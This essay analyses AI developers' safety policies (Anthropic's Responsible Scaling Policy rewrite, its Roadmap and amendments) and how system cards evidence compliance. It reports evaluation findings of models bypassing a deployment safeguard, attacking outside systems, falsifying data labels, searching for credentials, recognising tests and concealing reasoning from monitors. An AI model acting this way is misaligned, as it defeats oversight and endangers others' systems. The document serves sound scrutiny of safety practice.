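Until February 2026, Anthropic's central promise was much firmer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". This limit was on absolute risk, so it applied even if a rival's model was just as dangerous, and Anthropic had to stop if it couldn't build the safeguards.

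Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this rule with a table that lists, for each capability threshold, what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For weapons that a novice could make with a model's help, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. For automated AI research, its recommendations go well beyond its plans. Under those recommendations, a developer should be able to argue that using or stealing the model would not make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic broadly expects to lead the industry but can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

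Anthropic also stopped using AI Safety Levels to specify the protections future models will need. It found lists of controls too rigid for distant dangers, and instead describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. It now uses the levels only to name protections already in place.

Anthropic now relies in part on two new publications. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The Risk Report has to explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. Anthropic says it will also address any gaps between what it does and what it recommends to the industry, hoping that publicising them will lead to better policy.

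Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally give final approval to each Risk Report and any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to choose some of its directors.

The procedure changes when Anthropic relies on marginal risk. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it must explain four things:

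- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors';
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what good it does by continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

This is a real check, because directors and trustees can refuse. But managers need the extra approval only if their case depends on marginal risk, not if the chief executive concludes that the absolute risk is low. Current tests are ambiguous enough to leave some room for that conclusion. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its marginal contribution is limited, so the check depends heavily on how candidly it keeps that promise.

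### Competitors' behaviour as a condition

An appendix to the new policy restores a duty to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

In one situation, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model or is about to have one can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it does.

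The appendix also covers individual safety measures. If a competitor has a significantly better one that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These conditions leave out the case that people worry about most. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to cross the threshold, and one competitor has excellent safeguards while the other has hardly any. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. If the careless company dropped out, Anthropic would have to match the careful one, so a single reckless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from that obligation.

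The standard of evidence also favours continuing development. Anthropic commits to a delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, and it admits that in many cases it won't have enough information. Companies rarely tell each other much about unreleased models. Zinner reports that Anthropic now considers the threshold met. If so, its duty to delay may depend on having clear evidence that no competitor will reach the threshold soon, which it probably lacks because it has several strong competitors.

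OpenAI's 2025 framework has the opposite default. Its safeguards apply unless the company has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. Even then, OpenAI may adjust its requirements only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. So when OpenAI knows little about its rivals, it has to keep its safeguards, whereas Anthropic in the same position has no duty to delay. OpenAI's default is the safer of the two, although being more protective than a rival requires little if the rival has no safeguards.

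Google's wording leaves it the most freedom. In the February 2025 edition of its framework, it described the mitigations that depend on wide adoption as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It didn't specify how many would have to fail to do so, or what evidence of this it would need.

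### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justifies its rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, a situation in which each party acting alone can't achieve what all of them could achieve together. Its argument has five premises:

1. Society should care about the total risk from all AI developers, not the risk from one.
2. If one developer paused to build safeguards, others might carry on without strong ones.
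3. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. At higher levels of capability, a single company may be unable to put adequate safeguards in place.
5. Governments are unlikely to require such safeguards of everyone soon.

Anthropic concludes that it should promise unilaterally only what it can achieve unilaterally, and campaign for the rest.

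The premise about total risk is true, but one company's share of the risk still counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four developers independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If one stops and the others carry on as before, it drops to about 5.9%. The pause would make the world less safe only if it raised the risk from each of the other three by more than about a third, to roughly 2.7% or higher.

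Whether a pause could have such an effect depends partly on the type of danger. Misuse risk depends mostly on the developer with the weakest safeguards, because attackers can switch to its model, so one company's pause may achieve little. But if a model might sabotage its own developer's safety research, that particular risk goes away when the developer stops. A reckless rival is a separate danger that existed anyway.

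The claim that others would carry on is a forecast. Anthropic concedes that the situation has not yet arisen, though it thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The forecast is also somewhat at odds with the company's beliefs about its own influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices spread because recruits, and sometimes customers, reward the companies that adopt them. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead. Anthropic also credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. Pausing is a much greater sacrifice for a rival than publishing a framework, so Anthropic's example would surely have less influence in this case, but that influence is left out of the argument for the rewrite entirely.

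A careful developer with a leading position could probably pause for a few weeks and keep that position, but an open-ended pause might well force it out of frontier development. The old policy set no time limit on a pause, which would have ended only when the safeguards were ready.

The premise about safeguards is well supported for security. As Anthropic notes, RAND describes its level 5 as "currently not possible", and thinks that reaching it will probably take help from the national security community. But in 2023, METR and Anthropic had proposed a pause for exactly the case where a company can't make its model safe enough. The difficulty of the safeguards explains why the promise would have been hard to keep, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should have dropped it.

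Anthropic reports that government policy has shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety discussions have made little progress at the federal level in the United States. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would provide the evidence to change this, but the evidence was too ambiguous. For instance, Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of biological risk, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

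This is a good case against promising to pause regardless of what rivals do, but a weaker case for replacing that promise with such narrow duties. Anthropic could have kept the pause as its default and listed the conditions for an exception, much as METR's escape clause did in 2023.

### The charge of broken promises

Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about model releases, even if it honors everything in the policy. He objects that the company promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one.

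Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, giving his own views in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had specifically warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. But he grants that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

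The charge against Anthropic is weak if judged by the policy's wording. Anthropic had reserved the right to change the rule, announced the change openly, and says it did so before reaching capability levels at which the old requirements might have been impossible to meet. But a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when the company has strong reasons not to pause. Anyone who had supported Anthropic, joined it or argued against regulation because of that promise had reason to feel misled about how firm it was.

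Williams and Freund defend the change because they think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. This is convincing if Anthropic would have broken the old promise, and the change is fairly strong evidence that it would have. The timing still mattered, because Anthropic amended the policy early, when critics could not point to a specific model that lacked adequate safeguards.

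Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything like the Roadmap or the Risk Reports. They think the net effect will depend on how Anthropic implements the changes and how others react.

Mowshowitz has since become more positive about disclosure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he named the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the points at which the board or the Trust can object as the commitments that seemed to matter most, though he considered them soft. He was sceptical about the Risk Reports at first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report*, about the August 2026 edition, he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that it didn't have to disclose. This is good evidence that outsiders learn more under the new policy, but it doesn't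 answer his complaint that the policy barely constrains releases.

### The Roadmap's record so far

Anthropic wants the Roadmap to be a "forcing function", a public deadline that makes different parts of a company cooperate on work with no immediate commercial reward. It promises to try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it failed to achieve them. Anthropic publishes a dated list of changes with the current goals, and its *Previous goals* preserves the original wording of goals it has completed, changed or dropped. The target for the policy proposals comes from the May 2026 version of the Roadmap.

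| Goal | Target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how customer data retention affects safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic finished on 29 March, then decided against a follow-up goal |
| Launch of unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic reported on 2 April that it had begun two |
| Study of an isolated, extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Anthropic moved the date to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" the substance |
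| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Anthropic built it |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic declared the goal fulfilled on 8 July |
| Measures to keep Claude in line with its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic met most of the goal, then retired it |
| Jailbreak testing at least as good as that of paid outsiders | 1 January 2027 | Anthropic declared it complete on 6 October 2026 |

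This is a respectable record, although Anthropic does its own grading. The jailbreak result is the most specific. Anthropic built an automated system to attack three generations of its biological weapons filters and compared it with the best human submission on each of eight questions. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, taking one or two days where the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Anthropic set, ran and judged the test, but it reported enough detail for an expert to see that the claim covers only biological weapons filters and those eight questions.

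Anthropic postponed the study of a secure research environment to put more people on a broader programme of security improvements. It later admitted that it hadn't focused on the physical security controls in the original plan, again because it had prioritised other work. These may have been sensible choices, but a deadline puts less pressure on a company that can move it whenever something else seems more urgent.

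The constitution goal is the weakest case. Claude's constitution is Anthropic's public description of how it wants the model to behave. Anthropic had planned to check its training data against the constitution systematically, but it stopped running the check routinely after a sample turned up nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. The check may have been redundant, or it may have been insensitive, since the goal was to look for egregious inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect. Anthropic also tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the goal, eighteen days after the target date, while it reconsiders which goals work best for alignment.

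Anthropic had already loosened one part of this goal in July, in what it called a clarification. It had originally planned to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes, but the 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic changed the internal version on 1 January and deployed such a model on 1 May, the deadline would now be the end of July instead of the beginning of April.

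Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target for the broad security programme is 1 July 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by the time its systems can automate that work, but the security programme may not be among them.

### How companies amend their policies

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. It does not have to give advance notice or get any outsider's consent, and the Trust cannot veto amendments.

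A footnote from 14 May 2025 shows how much a small amendment can matter. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that Anthropic had to keep out. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Anthropic argued that jailbreaks were the likelier route to mass misuse, and that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they didn't significantly affect the risk. For automated research, it worried more about sabotage by the AI than about theft.

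Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it narrowed the standard in the same month that it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards and had to start meeting that standard. The reasoning may have been sound, and nothing in the change log indicates that Anthropic would otherwise have failed to comply, but outsiders had no chance to question the change before it took effect. In explaining the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic said it could have defined higher safety levels in ways that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The footnote raises a milder version of the same concern.

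Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; new wording on internal feedback; statement that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too | Little change |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | The Trust can request an external review and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
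| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel weapons; new rules on analyses between Risk Reports | Mixed |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose redactions; at least 200 employees, no longer all regular-clearance staff, see the unredacted report; a report may describe the situation up to 30 days earlier | Stricter on redactions, looser on internal circulation |

Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. In the added sentence, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing even where the appendix on competitors doesn't require it. This is reassuring as a statement of intent, but it creates no duty, and Anthropic said it had always been free to pause.

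The full texts of versions 3.0 and 3.4 show changes that the summaries barely mention or leave out. Version 3.0 required separate internal reviewers to give comprehensive feedback on each Risk Report. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to solicit comprehensive internal feedback, which need not come from separate reviewers.

The rules for internal models have changed more. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to include an internal model in its Risk Report if it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models under any threshold, including those for weapons. Version 3.4 requires this only for risks from misalignment or automated research. A model that was much better at designing pathogens, but posed no more risk in those two areas, could stay out of the report until its release. The narrower rule is defensible while only staff can use the model, but someone could still steal it.

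Flexible rules can also become stricter quickly. OpenAI announced tighter protections in August and November 2026 but set them out in documents separate from its 2025 framework, so the framework alone gives an outdated picture of its rules.

Anthropic has adopted measures beyond its formal duties. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models, delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, and adopted a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

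Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would recognise the point at which Anthropic should stop, and then act on it. With its old policy, Anthropic tried to settle this in advance by specifying when it would have to stop. Under version 3.4, the decision rests mainly with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic can drop its new voluntary measures without amending the policy.

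## Model cards and system cards as evidence of compliance

When a company releases a model, the system card is the main public evidence of whether the company followed its scaling policy. The format began as a short document to help people choose a suitable model.

### From a short form to a long report

Mitchell and colleagues gave their model card nine sections.

| Section | What the developer writes there |
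|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The main uses and users, and the uses the model isn't meant for |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments that could affect how well it works |
| Metrics | The measures of performance, and any cut-off scores for decisions |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them |
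| Training data | The same for the training data, where possible |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Ethical issues the model raises |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice |

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends reporting results for combinations of groups because averages can hide a failure. It cites a 1976 lawsuit in which a Black woman accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The judges saw that the company employed many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, but missed that the women were all white and the Black workers all men. A face detector could likewise do well on women overall and on darker-skinned people overall, but still fail on darker-skinned women.

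The nine sections leave out most of what a scaling policy covers, including safeguards, what a malicious user could do with the model, and the developer's reasons for releasing it. The only thresholds are technical cut-offs, such as the score at which a toxicity filter hides a comment. Readers were supposed to decide for themselves whether the model suited their purpose.

In system cards, frontier developers report tests for dangerous capabilities, describe their safeguards, present their findings on the model's alignment, and state whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) starts with the tests under the company's RSP, then covers cyberattacks, harmful requests and the model's safety as an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, health advice, factual errors, the model's willingness to get around restrictions,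 and how easily a monitor could catch it misbehaving. Both cards also include findings from outside testers.

Model cards and system cards still give little detail about training data. Mitchell and her colleagues accepted that developers might not be able to describe it, and OpenAI describes the datasets in a single sentence in its section on Astra's data.

These documents vary widely in length. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasts Anthropic's 150 pages on that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, and his *GPT 5.5* calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" beside Anthropic's recent ones. But a longer document can still omit results a reader needs. Mowshowitz complains that Google repeatedly named a test and said it had learned a lot from it without reporting the results, and that Anthropic did the same in several places.

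### Checking a card one clause at a time

To check a card against a policy, a reader can take one clause from the policy, turn it into a question and look for the entry in the card that answers it. The clause then gets one of three marks:

- checkable, if the card contains enough detail for a knowledgeable reader to disagree with the company's answer;
- asserted, if the company gives its answer without that detail;
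- absent, if the company gives no answer, or names a test and withholds the result.

"Checkable" doesn't mean that the company is right, only that someone could find out if it were wrong.

The reader also needs to compare the policy in force on the card's date with the version before it. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) is dated 28 May, two days after the company replaced its threshold for novel weapons. A model used to cross the threshold if it could significantly help certain attackers, but now it has to be able to stand in for scarce experts. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross, and objects that Anthropic calls the change a clarification in the card but a revision in the policy. He is right that "clarification" is a poor word, since someone who read only the card could easily have concluded that nothing of substance had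 changed.

The table below applies the method to the opening summaries of the two September cards, where each company states its main verdicts. The clauses are worded generally enough to fit both policies. Anthropic uses Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 for comparison; they are a single model with two levels of safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier OpenAI model.

| Clause | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
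|---|---|---|
| The company decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold | Asserted. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, because it differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still has several weaknesses that kept that model below the threshold | Asserted. Astra is at the Critical level for cyberattacks, because with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance |
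| Safeguards against misuse match the model's abilities | Asserted. The biological safeguards are the same as for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Asserted. OpenAI has significantly strengthened its protections, and Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| The company guards against misaligned behaviour | Asserted. The risk of catastrophic harm is low, for reasons set out in the August 2026 Risk Report | Checkable. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks |

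Assertions are normal in a summary, and they tell a reader what to look for in the rest of the card, but some need more support than others. OpenAI's conclusion obliges it to pay for more safeguards, so a reader has less reason to doubt it, even if "Critical" also advertises how capable the model is. Anthropic's conclusion on novel weapons frees the company from a requirement, so it needs better evidence. An error there would matter less than it otherwise might, however, because Anthropic already applies expanded biological safeguards to Opus 5.5, and these would remain in place.

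On misuse, OpenAI reports jailbreak tests in the body of the card in which an automated attacker converses with the model and adapts its approach to the model's answers. If the attacker has ten attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that protect the model in use, so they measure only one layer of the defence. Readers can check whether Astra is harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, but they can't check whether it is hard enough to jailbreak, because neither company's policy sets a limit on successful attacks.

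OpenAI's evidence on misalignment is easier to examine. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means something a reasonable user wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol 73. OpenAI describes some of Astra's 34, including one where a safeguard allowed software to go live only from the main branch of the code and Astra rewrote the script to make an exception for an unreviewed branch. OpenAI also discloses that Astra did worse than Sol in one respect, searching for credentials more often.

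OpenAI says its framework requires safeguards for Astra even inside the company. It lists encryption of saved versions of the model, tighter access, monitoring of every use with tools, and alignment tests that can block internal use. It introduced the first of these controls after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents attacked a site that hosts AI models during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI had to pause work that didn't comply, so some internal work had started before all the safeguards covered it. This may not be a breach, since OpenAI had not yet rated Astra Critical, but readers can find such details only by checking a card against a particular clause.

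### What makes a test result informative

Suppose a company reports that its model scored 62% on a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. By itself the number means very little. A reader also needs to know:

- what the questions were, and how they relate to making a weapon;
- how hard the testers tried to get good answers;
- how people do on the same questions;
- what score the company had decided in advance would make it act;
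- how it got from the score to its verdict.

If biology graduates score 30% and specialists 60%, the model may be giving novices expert help. If graduates score 80%, it probably isn't.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, sets a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of exemplary reporting. It was written because model reports often contained too little information for outsiders to vouch for the quality of the tests. Developers can use STREAM as a checklist before they publish, and outsiders can use it to assess reports afterwards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to assess three frontier model reports from the spring of 2025, all older than the standard. The latter paper notes that several developers already share many details with national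 AI safety institutes and other selected bodies, and argues for publishing more so that a much wider range of experts can suggest improvements.

A standard like this measures how well a company reports its tests. A company could describe a weak test perfectly, though readers could then at least see that it was weak. The first version covers only chemistry and biology, so it doesn't apply to the cyber verdict on Astra or to Anthropic's verdict on automated AI research.

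Small details of a task can greatly change an evaluation's result. Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack unrelated outside software projects during simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A model card that reported only the second figure would have made Astra look thirty times safer than one that reported only the first.

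Reported attack success rates depend just as much on the number of attempts allowed. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried to hijack Astra with instructions hidden in the material it was working on. It estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time if they had 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates for a single attempt would be about 0.6% and 2%. Both pairs of rates could accurately describe the same experiment, so a company could make its model look safer by reporting only the single-attempt rates.

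Sometimes a company admits that its elicitation fell short. One test of Claude Opus 4.6 measured whether the model could time harmful actions to avoid notice. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic thought the model was under-elicited enough to reduce confidence in the result, and had no alternative test. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but a low score on such a test is weak evidence in a safety argument.

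Detecting rare behaviour takes many test runs. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance (0.9983¹⁰⁰) of seeing no falsification. When prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, but even that result leaves some doubt. Statisticians would put the upper limit on its true rate in that situation at about 3 in 20,000, and the limit doesn't apply to other situations.

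Preset scores have become harder to use because many tests are now too easy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6 and automated research rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most autonomy tests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained in the summer that the problem remained and Anthropic showed no sign of fixing it. People who work with a model every day may well judge it better than an outdated test does. But outsiders can't repeat the survey, and the respondents work for the company whose release depended on the result.

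Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. These are the two parts of its threshold for automated research. It adds that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026) tested the model through an API over ten business days on five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. These questions closely resemble the threshold, but METR states that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the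 final text. Anthropic can therefore fairly describe the tests as consistent with its conclusion, but they don't confirm it.

Anthropic often supports its verdict on a new model by comparing it with an older one. *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) states that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5. *System Card: Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the larger Claude models, and the Opus 4.8 card makes one with the company's most capable model at the time. This reasoning is sound as long as the verdict on the older model was right and the new model is no better. But Anthropic rates Opus 5.5 "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1 for AI research, and slight gains accumulate. If each of five models were 10% better than the last, the fifth would be about 61% better than the model Anthropic had originally tested against the threshold.

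Mowshowitz accepts these comparisons for Opus 5 but asks whether its lower price and higher speed would change the answer. They could for automated research, because Anthropic's threshold depends on whether models could replace its researchers at no more than five times the cost. A model that matches an older one's capabilities at half the price is closer to that threshold.

### Publication dates and later corrections

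A system card is most useful if it comes out no later than the model. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model, along with a summary, *Safety overview* (2026). Anthropic dated the Opus 5.5 card 22 September, the day of its announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Its other cards from that summer are dated 28 May (Opus 4.8), 30 June (Sonnet 5), 24 July (Opus 5) and 1 September (*System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026).

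When a company publishes a card on the day of release, outsiders have no time to read well over a hundred pages and object before people start using the model. If outsiders later find a serious gap, the company has to decide whether to withdraw a product that customers depend on, which is much harder than delaying one.

Supporting evidence can also arrive after the card. Anthropic had published the Opus 4.6 card by 6 February 2026, when it made small corrections. On 10 February it published the separate report on whether the model might sabotage its work, and then added links to the report. For at least four days, readers had the card without the fuller argument on one of the main risks.

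In other cases, a company can omit a document without breaking the rules. Anthropic has to produce a separate risk analysis only when it releases a significantly more capable model. When it writes that Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 doesn't advance the frontier, it is also explaining why that analysis isn't required. OpenAI covered two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to the Astra card. This is a sensible way to avoid repetition, but someone looking for a card under either model's name could conclude that there was none.

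Developers also revise cards after publication, and both companies list the changes.

| Card | Date in 2026 | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 February | One benchmark score, by 0.1 points, and the wording of an earlier commitment |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 June | The description of one test's limit, from a million tokens (the units of text a model processes) to an unlimited budget |
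| GPT-6 Astra | 9 September | More on the limits of the alignment tests, and the removal of a comparison plot |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22 September | Health scores, after OpenAI found a misconfigured test, and the appendix on two more models |

Some of these corrections matter more than they may seem. A model may do better on a test with an unlimited token budget than on one that stops at a million tokens. Anthropic also corrected the commitment in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) about which later models would get a sabotage report. It changed "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models", explaining that this was what it had originally promised in the Opus 4.5 card. That explanation makes the change a correction rather than a retreat. It is still awkward that Anthropic misquoted its own promise, and anyone who relied on the first version would have expected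 more than the company had offered.

OpenAI's revision of 9 September was more substantial. In it, OpenAI stressed that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh the good results against the remaining failures and the limits of monitoring. People who read the card on release day, when public attention was probably highest, saw a less cautious version. A dated list of changes lets outsiders notice this if they return to the card.

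### Unreleased models, later changes and recognised tests

System cards accompany releases, so a model that a company uses only internally may never get one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes how it covers unreleased models. OpenAI's account of how it protected Astra internally is informative, but OpenAI published it on 3 September, almost four weeks after saying the model might be at the Critical level. During those weeks, the people most exposed to a failure of the internal controls, including anyone whose systems an escaped agent might attack, could rely only on OpenAI's brief public statements.

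A model card describes a product that keeps changing after release. Anthropic says it gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin against cyber jailbreaks while it works on reducing false alarms, so the safeguards in place at release are due to change. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with this. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company can edit at any time, and businesses that build their own products on the model may not use the same one. On 29 September, 26 days after publishing the original tests, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card for "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra.

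A verdict can also go out of date because the company changes its mind about what is coming. In its September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic described the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists", but in November it changed its expectations and declared its threshold for automated research met. The November declaration doesn't make the card wrong, since Anthropic was judging one finished model, but it would have surprised a reader who took the card as a description of the company's situation.

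Test results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one high level of reasoning effort and 51% at the maximum. Given this awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered that the cyber exercises might be simulated, so its attacks there may overstate what it would do to real targets. But the institute noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

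OpenAI tried to measure how much awareness of being tested affected the results of its simulation of coding work. Astra voiced awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. Astra voiced awareness in about 5,200 tasks and had 39 fewer flags than Sol overall. For awareness to explain the whole difference, Astra would have to have suppressed 39 serious acts in those tasks. That would be a rate of 0.75%, about twelve times its flag rate across all the tasks, which is possible but doesn't seem likely.

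This reasoning covers only awareness that the model puts into words. OpenAI detects it by reading the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning before it answers, and used the same text to judge misbehaviour in the simulation. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to Astra revealing less rather than behaving better. Results that don't rely on the model's reasoning, such as whether it attacked a planted target, are more reassuring on this point. In OpenAI's test with planted targets, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55% of runs at maximum effort and Astra in none, although Astra could have recognised that test too. If later models become harder to monitor in the same way, OpenAI expects that it would soon be much less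 confident that it can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

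## How compliance is checked inside and outside the company

Readers of a system card have to trust that the company ran its tests properly and followed its own rules. The people better placed to check are staff who see the raw results, directors who can demand explanations, and outside reviewers whom the company lets in. Anthropic relies on all three, and in the autumn of 2026 they faced a difficult judgment about its threshold for automated AI research.

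### Checks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the policy's one clear owner but a weak check on it, because the officer helps approve reports on a process he or she runs.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are further from the daily work. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the Trust regularly. The Trust also has a new right to request an external review of a Risk Report. This could be a powerful check, because trustees who aren't AI researchers can have researchers examine the report. According to Mowshowitz, who went through the August 2026 Risk Report, the trustees had not yet requested a review.

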